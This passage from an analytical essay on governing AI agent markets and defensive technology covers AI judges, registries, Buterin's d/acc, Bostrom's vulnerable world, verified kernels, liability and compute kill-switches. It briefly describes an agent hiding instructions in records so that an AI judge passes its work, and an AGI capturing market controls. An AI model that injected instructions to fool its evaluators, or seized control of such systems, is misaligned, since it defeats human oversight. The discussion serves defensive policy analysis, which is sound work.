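Owners may not want to use an enclosure if their agents already work well on the open internet. Chan and colleagues suggest attracting agents to separate channels by making these faster and simpler than websites built for people. They warn that this may be urgent, since the channels' advantage will shrink as agents get better at using ordinary websites.

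### Who judges, and who runs the registry

An AI judge has to read material from the agent it is judging, so Porter could hide an instruction in the patient records telling the judge to pass the work. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore calls for independent bodies to supply the judges and test them strictly. This protection matters more when the stake is larger, because an operator about to lose 20,000 would gain by paying any bribe below that amount.

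Using several judges makes bribery harder, but the judges also need a reason to be accurate. In *TRUST* (2026), auditors of AI systems stake their own money and may lose it if they disagree with the consensus. An earlier version, *TRUST* (2025), assumes that honest auditors can make mistakes and will sometimes be penalised for them.

This can punish an auditor for being the only one to notice a problem. Suppose agreeing with the consensus earns 1 and disagreeing loses 2 on average. An auditor finds a subtle flaw and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the others have missed it. Reporting the flaw has an expected payoff of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 2 = −1.1, while keeping quiet has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. The auditor therefore keeps quiet, and the market misses the kind of harm for which experts are most needed.

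Whoever runs the directory has even more power than a judge. Under the DeepMind plan, the market can revoke an agent's identity and freeze its stake, so a company or government that controlled the directory could shut out its competitors. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges this danger and adds that a patchwork AGI might itself take over the controls. A public blockchain has no single operator to capture, but the experience of ERC-8004 shows that one person can pose as thousands if nobody checks who is behind an identity.

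Dividing the work among several organisations would help, because capturing one of them would not give anyone control of the market. One could verify owners, another could hold stakes and a third could appoint judges. The DeepMind plan also mentions competing, licensed private regulators. They might compete by being lenient, as TRUSTe's record suggests, unless a government checked their work.

A bad choice may be hard to correct later. Chan and colleagues give the example of the protocol that directs traffic between internet networks, which does not verify the routes that networks announce. In 2008, an internet provider in Pakistan tried to block YouTube there and accidentally took it down worldwide. A safer version of the protocol has spread slowly, partly because it brings little benefit until many networks use it.

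### When users can enforce the rules themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work suggests that some markets might not need a powerful central authority. She studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, and found that users had often managed them for generations under rules they made and enforced themselves. In her laboratory experiments, which Ruan and Zhang summarise, groups that could not communicate achieved 37 per cent of the best possible result, while those that could talk repeatedly and impose their own penalties achieved 97 to 100 per cent. People also obeyed rules more often when they had made them than when an outsider imposed the same ones.

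AI agents may need penalties more than people do. Ruan and Zhang cite a 2025 replication by Dante in which language-model agents achieved the best possible result when they could make agreements and punish breaches, but failed when they could only talk.

In Ostrom's successful communities, people generally knew who belonged to the group, could see what others took and punished first offences lightly. AI agents could monitor each other more easily than people can, since an activity record can show everything an agent takes. Light first penalties would also suit agents, because an honest agent wrongly found guilty would lose much less than its whole stake. But if agents can return under new names, the group can't know who its members are, so even a self-governing market would need someone to verify identities.

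Self-governance also works only if the users themselves suffer the harm. Agents that share a cluttered database all get worse search results, so they have good reason to penalise whoever clutters it. Sellers that keep prices high have no such reason, because the harm falls on their customers. Letting these sellers write and enforce their own rules may only make their cartel more effective. The dental patients are also outsiders, so the power to take Porter's stake should belong to someone who answers to the patients.

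## Spreading defensive technology instead of concentrating control

A market can fine or expel a bad agent like Porter, but it cannot punish someone who runs an agent outside every market and wants to do harm. Governments could respond by limiting who may have powerful technology. They could also help everyone get better protection, so that most attacks fail even if many people can attempt them. Decentralised protective structures are arrangements, such as door locks, that limit harm without depending on one controlling authority. A town where every house has a good lock needs fewer police, and nobody has to work out in advance who the burglars are.

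### From active shields to defensive acceleration

The idea goes back at least to 1986, when *Engines of Creation* considered how people might survive nanotechnology, which would let them build machines out of individual molecules. Some of these machines might copy themselves and spread too fast for any army to stop. Drexler proposed active shields, automated defences that would find and destroy dangerous machines much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. Their designers would build in limits to stop anyone from using a shield to attack.

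Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed a broader version in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential (speeding up some technologies more than others). Buterin thinks technology has done far more good than harm, but he doesn't expect the pursuit of profit to direct it towards safe uses. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of deliberate support.

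He also argues that easy defence makes free societies possible. Switzerland has kept a very decentralised government among powerful neighbours, partly because mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people tend to accept a strong protector, who may never give up power.

In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin restated his criteria that a technology should help defenders more than attackers and should not give more power to a central authority. An air filter meets both criteria, because it is hard to hurt anyone with one and its owner can run it without permission. A national missile shield may meet the first but not the second, because a government has to control it. Free plans for attack drones spread power but fail the first criterion. Buterin also wants people to keep building, since he thinks a general slowdown would reward whoever cheated most.

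He divides defence into four areas.

| Area | Threat | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, solar power with batteries |
| Biological | Natural and engineered epidemics | Air filters, wastewater testing, vaccines with open designs |
| Cyber | Hacking and other attacks where people readily agree who the attacker is | Security chips in phones, hardened operating systems |
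| Information | Scams and falsehoods, where people often disagree about who the attacker is | Community Notes, prediction markets |

Community Notes lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts, and favours corrections that people with opposing political views agree are helpful. Prediction markets let people bet on future events, so the prices show how likely bettors think each event is.

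Buterin admits that some technologies don't fit neatly on either side. AI is the most important of these. A model that finds security flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital's engineers fix them or help a blackmailer exploit them. Whether such a model is defensive depends largely on who gets access first and how quickly they can act on what it finds.

### How good the defences have to be

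Suppose 1,000 actors have a technology that could cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing one in any year, on purpose or by accident. If their chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5 per cent a year. Defences that prevent nine in ten of these catastrophes cut this to about 1 per cent. If the technology then becomes cheaper and ten times as many actors have it, the risk returns to 9.5 per cent.

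| Actors | Attempts blocked | Risk in one year | Risk in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 1% |

A single improvement in defence therefore doesn't help for long if the number of capable actors keeps growing. If that number doubled every year, blocking nine attempts in ten would offset a little over three years of growth. Even a risk of 1 per cent a year would make a catastrophe within a century more likely than not.

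The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied reasoning of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* summarises the hypothesis as the claim that technological development under conditions like today's will make the devastation of civilisation likely. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that destroys any civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing electricity through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. This turned out to be physically impossible, but nobody knew that beforehand.

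Bostrom thinks a world that drew such a ball could survive only with much stronger global government and with policing that could stop nearly anyone from using it. To illustrate what that policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads encrypted video and sound for computers to analyse, though he does not simply recommend this.

In the table's terms, Bostrom's policing reduces how often anyone makes an attempt, while Buterin's defences reduce how often an attempt succeeds. A society could do some of each. Multiplying the two rates gives the frequency of successful attempts, so preventing nine in ten attempts lowers that frequency as much as defeating nine in ten of those made.

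Buterin objects to relying on policing mainly because the authority in charge can be dangerous too. If that authority had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, through tyranny or a terrible mistake, it would be as dangerous as the 1,000 actors in the second row. Central bodies do make mistakes. Buterin points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* recounts that in 2015 the American army's Dugway Proving Ground accidentally sent live anthrax to laboratories in several states.

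People also seem reluctant to trust anyone with that much control. In 2023 Buterin ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let one group monopolise it. Delay won all nine, though people who answer Buterin's polls probably distrust central power more than most.

These objections show that central control is risky, but not that defence will be good enough. There might be no defence that could block even half of all attempts to use Bostrom's easy nuclear bomb. Buterin replied to a version of this worry in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that an attacker's advantage in one area need not be fatal, because defence in other areas can make up for it. For example, cannons could destroy castles, but they did not give attackers the advantage in every kind of warfare.

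That reply works only where the defences protect against the same harm. Securing a computer doesn't protect its owner from disease. If the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack fell from 5 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent while the risk from engineered diseases stayed at 5 per cent, the total would still be about 5.1 per cent, almost all of it from disease. Nobody yet knows whether Bostrom's hypothesis is true, but Buterin's approach requires good defences against every technology that could cause a catastrophe.

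### When more effort favours the defender

The offence-defence balance is the amount of resources needed to attack successfully compared with the amount needed to prevent the attack. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that this balance, which people often treat as a fixed property of a technology, can also change when both sides invest more. In some conflicts, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For instance, an army too small to guard its whole border leaves gaps for an invader, but once it has grown enough to cover the border, it can use additional troops to strengthen its defences there.

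They apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program has ten security flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a chance p of finding any given flaw. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender doesn't, which happens with probability p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker can use at least one of the ten is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
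|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

If AI raises both sides' chance of finding a flaw from 1 to 50 per cent, the program becomes much more dangerous to use. It becomes about as safe as it was at the start if AI then raises that chance to 99 per cent. A policy of giving everyone better tools could therefore look like a failure for years before it worked. It could also do great damage in the meantime, which is a reason to give defenders the best tools first.

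The calculation assumes that a defender who finds a flaw also repairs it everywhere. But the developer has to write a repair, and every hospital and factory that uses the program has to install it. Publishing the repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI can help them work out how to exploit it before slower users install the repair. The last row is therefore a best case for the defender, and the protection of old equipment that no longer receives repairs may always fall far short of it.

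### Giving each program only what it needs

Another way to defend software is to limit what an attacker gains from a flaw. *Gaming the Future* (2022), by Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson, develops this idea as part of a plan for spreading power widely as technology advances. Its security principle, usually called the principle of least authority, is that each component should get only the authority it needs for its task. This extends the memory protection that Miller and Drexler proposed for software markets in 1988.

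Most desktop computers traditionally do the opposite and let a program do anything its user can. A card game needs only a window on the screen and somewhere to store the score, but it can usually also delete the user's photographs or send out their tax records. Suppose a computer has 50 programs, each with a 1 per cent chance of containing malicious code. If every program can read the user's bank details, the chance that a malicious one can do so is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if only the banking program can read them.

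This works only if the kernel, the part of the operating system that enforces the limits, is itself secure. The kernel controls access to the computer's memory and devices. A microkernel is a kernel that leaves out everything that can run outside it. One microkernel, seL4, has about 9,000 lines of code, according to slides by one of its developers (Heiser, 2015), compared with about 100,000 for Mach, an early microkernel. A program running on seL4 can use a file or device only if it holds a digital key to it, called a capability, and the program can't make keys for itself.

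seL4 is small enough that its developers could prove mathematically that the code does what its specification requires, with a computer checking each step of the proof. They have since used it in more demanding settings. CSIRO's Data61, in *seL4 developers launch open source foundation*, lists defence systems and autonomous air and ground vehicles among its uses. One project, for the American defence research agency DARPA, included an unmanned helicopter. Professional hackers started with control of one part of its software, but they could not break out of that part to reach the flight controls.

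Data61, the Australian research group behind much of this work, describes the code as verified to be "fully secure". That is too strong, because the proof assumes that the hardware works as its makers describe, and some chips have leaked secrets through tiny differences in timing. Verification also can't stop an owner from giving a program too much access. An AI agent that can use someone's email, bank account and work files could do enormous damage even on a perfect kernel, because the kernel would correctly allow everything the agent did.

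The other obstacle is the amount of work involved. The original proof took about 20 person-years, including building the necessary tools, while the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines. AI might greatly reduce the work such proofs take, and Buterin counts formal verification among the technologies that could make computers far more secure. A checker can reject a wrong proof no matter how clever or dishonest its author is, so people could use proofs written by an AI they did not trust. They would still have to make sure that the specification described what they wanted.

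### Defending computers and defending bodies

AI has already helped attackers a lot. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the British government's AI Security Institute found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. That figure is now a year old, and the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did much harder work.

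The same report estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A company can refuse to help hackers or close their accounts, but it can't do either once they run an equally capable model on their own computers. The lag is therefore roughly how long defenders have to prepare, and installing repairs quickly may matter as much as finding the flaws. If a new closed model can find a flaw in January and an open one can find it in July, a hospital that installs the repair by May is safe from the open one, while a hospital that takes nine months is exposed from July until October.

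Automated repair has also made progress. DARPA ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. An average task cost about 152 dollars, far less than a human expert would charge for several days of work. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, and the contest didn't measure how long users take to install a repair. Still, the results are good evidence that AI can do part of the defender's job cheaply.

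Biology is harder to defend than software, because a company can repair a million computers overnight but nobody can do that for a million people. Scientists designed a Covid vaccine within days of learning the virus's genetic sequence, but regulators first authorised it about 11 months later. Attackers may face a shorter wait. Buterin noted in 2023 that someone could design a genetic sequence, order it from a laboratory and receive it within five days. An engineered virus may also leave little trace of who released it, which weakens any threat of punishment.

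For these reasons Buterin favours defences that work before anyone has identified the disease, such as air filters, ventilation and far-UVC lamps. The lamps' ultraviolet light kills germs in the air and appears to be much safer for skin and eyes than ordinary ultraviolet. He imagines an outbreak in 2042 that ends after 60 per cent of people follow advice to wear a mask when a pocket device detects the virus and to stay at home if they test positive.

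The numbers in this story are plausible only because filters are already cleaning the air. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and the filters halve this to 1.5. The outbreak then shrinks if the 60 per cent who follow the advice pass on at least 56 per cent fewer infections. Without the filters, the virus would keep spreading even if those people infected nobody, because the other 40 per cent would still infect three people each, which averages 1.2 new infections per case across the whole group (0.4 × 3).

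Clean air also gives vaccine makers more time. If cases double every four days, 100 cases become about 18,000 in a month. If filters stretch the doubling time to 12 days, the same 100 cases become fewer than 600. Meeting Buterin's goal of a widely available vaccine within a month of first detection would be much more useful with the slower spread.

Progress is easier to measure in cyber defence than in biological defence. Researchers can attack a copy of a computer system thousands of times without hurting anyone, but they can't release a dangerous virus to see whether a city's filters would stop it. To test biological defences, they have to combine laboratory tests, studies of natural infections and computer models, so the 2042 story is much less certain than a result like DARPA's. Air filters are still worth buying even if nobody ever releases an engineered virus, because they also reduce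 colds, flu and exposure to smoke.

### Watching for attacks without a central watcher

An air filter protects people from a virus no matter who released it, but some attacks may be impossible to withstand once they begin. For these, *Gaming the Future* returns to Drexler's idea of active shields, in which a widely spread network of sensors would monitor laboratories and workshops for dangerous activity and robots would stop it.

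Duettmann, Miller and Peterson say they find this prospect alarming. Inspectors can detect nuclear tests without intruding much on private life, because ordinary people don't handle large amounts of uranium. But a dangerous molecule might come from the same small machine that makes a medicine, so detecting it could require sensors in people's homes. Their shield would need roughly as much surveillance as Bostrom's freedom tags, but would differ in who controlled the surveillance and what they could learn from it.

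They would encrypt the data so that people could see it only if it matched an agreed warning sign. A sniffer dog similarly reacts to explosives in a suitcase without revealing what else is inside. ThinThread, an early attempt at such a system, was an American surveillance programme that would have kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found good reason to suspect someone of a serious crime. The National Security Agency cancelled it and eventually used a system without those protections.

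Several independent groups would each run part of the shield and watch both the public and one another. If one group misused its robots, the others would work together to stop it, a form of the reciprocal accountability that Brin hopes for among AIs. But secret misuse of information is much harder to detect than a robot attack, because a group can leak private data without any outward sign.

False alarms would be a problem too. If the shield checked ten million machines every day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would send robots to about ten innocent people a day. Having a person review each case before a raid would prevent some of these mistakes, but it might take too long.

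The most dangerous moment might come before the shield is complete. A country that expects its rival to finish a shield first might fear that the rival will use it to take over, and could attack to prevent this. The same kind of commitment problem can lead states into preventive war. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson would like every country to switch on its part at the same time, but they admit that they have no simple answer and that a shield could turn into a permanent military takeover. Their proposal is therefore much less attractive than filters and secure software, and makes sense only for threats that those can't handle.

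### Two ways to buy time

In his first essay, Buterin said little about what to do if dangerous AI arrived before the defences. Critics in the AI safety community told him his plan might be enough if strong AI were 50 years away, but superintelligence could arrive in about six years, so people would also have to slow down dangerous technology. He found this the most convincing objection to his essay, and *d/acc* responds with two temporary measures, legal liability and a way to slow down AI hardware.

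Buterin would make users liable first, because they decide what an AI does. This would encourage developers to make tools that stay under their users' control. He would also hold companies that offer or develop AI liable, since many users couldn't pay for a large disaster. His most unusual suggestion is that if an AI takes over equipment and does harm with it, the equipment's owner should be liable.

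Suppose a laboratory's badly protected computer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of letting a rogue AI do 10 million in damage to other people. The expected damage is 10,000 a year, and better security would cost 2,000. If a break-in would cost the laboratory itself an average of only 500 a year, it has no selfish reason to pay for the security. Full liability would give it one. But if the laboratory owned only 1 million, it could not pay more than that in damages, so its expected loss would be at most 1,500 a year, still less than the cost of security. Compulsory insurance could fix this if insurers charged less for secure equipment. Liability also doesn't apply to armies, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a catastrophe from superintelligence.

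If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical time. Industrial AI chips would contain a secure component that stopped them from working unless they received new digital signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would apply to every such chip at once, so governments could not quietly exempt their own armies. Ordinary laptops and phones would not need the signatures.

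In Gan's model of competing AI labs, computing power doubles every six months, so a cut of 90 per cent would set the labs back by about 20 months, and a cut of 99 per cent by about 40. Buterin doesn't expect either measure to last, because he assumes that what requires a supercomputer one year may run on a laptop five years later.

The plan is in tension with Buterin's dislike of central control. Any of the three bodies could stop almost all industrial AI by refusing to sign. If each had a 1 per cent chance a year of doing so by mistake, or because of a hack or a political quarrel, the chance of an unnecessary shutdown would be about 3 per cent a year. His safeguards limit this power, since the bodies could not favour one company or country over another. A country that made its own chips could still leave out the component, so the plan would need inspections and cooperation between rivals.

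Defence may also fail to address Buterin's deeper worry that people could become the pets of superintelligent AIs even if nobody attacks them. He doubts that several competing AIs would stay equally strong for long. Ethereum's community reduced the share of its network running the most popular program from over 70 per cent to under 45 per cent, but this took deliberate effort, and people could not impose such a balance on AIs more powerful than themselves. He hopes that people will instead extend their own minds, at first with AI tools that involve them at each step and later by connecting computers directly to their brains. This is the most speculative part of his plan, and hackers could attack the brain implants.

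### Who pays for protection

Many defensive technologies are public goods, meaning that they benefit people whether or not those people pay. Suppose a café could run far-UVC lamps for 1,000 a year. Each year, they would save the owner 200 in staff sick days and prevent 3,000 worth of illness among customers and the people those customers would have infected. The lamps are worthwhile overall, but the owner would lose 800 a year by installing them. Customers might pay a little more for clean air if the café displayed its air quality, but the people they would have infected won't pay, because they will never know that the café protected them.

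Open-source software has the same problem. Thousands of companies may rely on a small program that one volunteer maintains, and each would benefit if somebody else paid to check it. Patents and secret designs can make defensive products more profitable, but Buterin argues that secrecy in areas such as vaccines makes people trust the products less. Developers who give their designs away need another source of money. The Balvi fund, for example, supports open-source work on airborne disease with a cryptocurrency windfall from 2021, but other projects can hardly count on getting one.

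Governments can pay for public goods through taxes, as they do for sewers and armies. Buterin worries that this lets a small group decide what everyone needs, so he helped to develop an alternative called quadratic funding, which gives much more weight to broad support than to a single rich donor. A project's total funding equals the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, and a shared pool pays whatever the donors didn't. A project with one donation of 100 gets only that 100, while a project with 100 donations of 1 gets (100 × √1)² = 10,000, of which the pool pays 9,900.

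This formula also rewards cheating. One person who splits 100 among 100 fake accounts gets the same 10,000, so the fund has to verify identities. The lack of such checks let people fake reputations in the ERC-8004 registries. Visible projects also tend to get more funding than obscure ones, such as the volunteer's program.

Buterin's newer proposal, deep funding, tries to correct for popularity. Jurors compare two projects at a time and estimate how much each contributed to a particular result, because people are bad at judging absolute value. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them. Competing AI models then estimate the comparisons the jurors didn't make, and the fund gives more weight to the models that best match the jurors' answers.

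None of these formulas distinguishes defensive projects from offensive ones. Buterin observed that a completely neutral version of quadratic funding would pay for both sides of a war. When he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, many users hated the idea. A fund for defensive technology therefore needs someone to decide which projects are defensive, and that person or committee will have some of the central power Buterin wants to avoid. This power is fairly mild, since a rejected project can look for money elsewhere.

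Protection also has to reach people who can't afford it. An outbreak can grow in a city without filters or wastewater testing until it is too large for better-equipped cities to keep out, and a hacker can use an old computer in a poor clinic to attack a rich bank. Wealthy countries and companies would therefore gain from paying for some of their neighbours' defences, although each would prefer that another paid.
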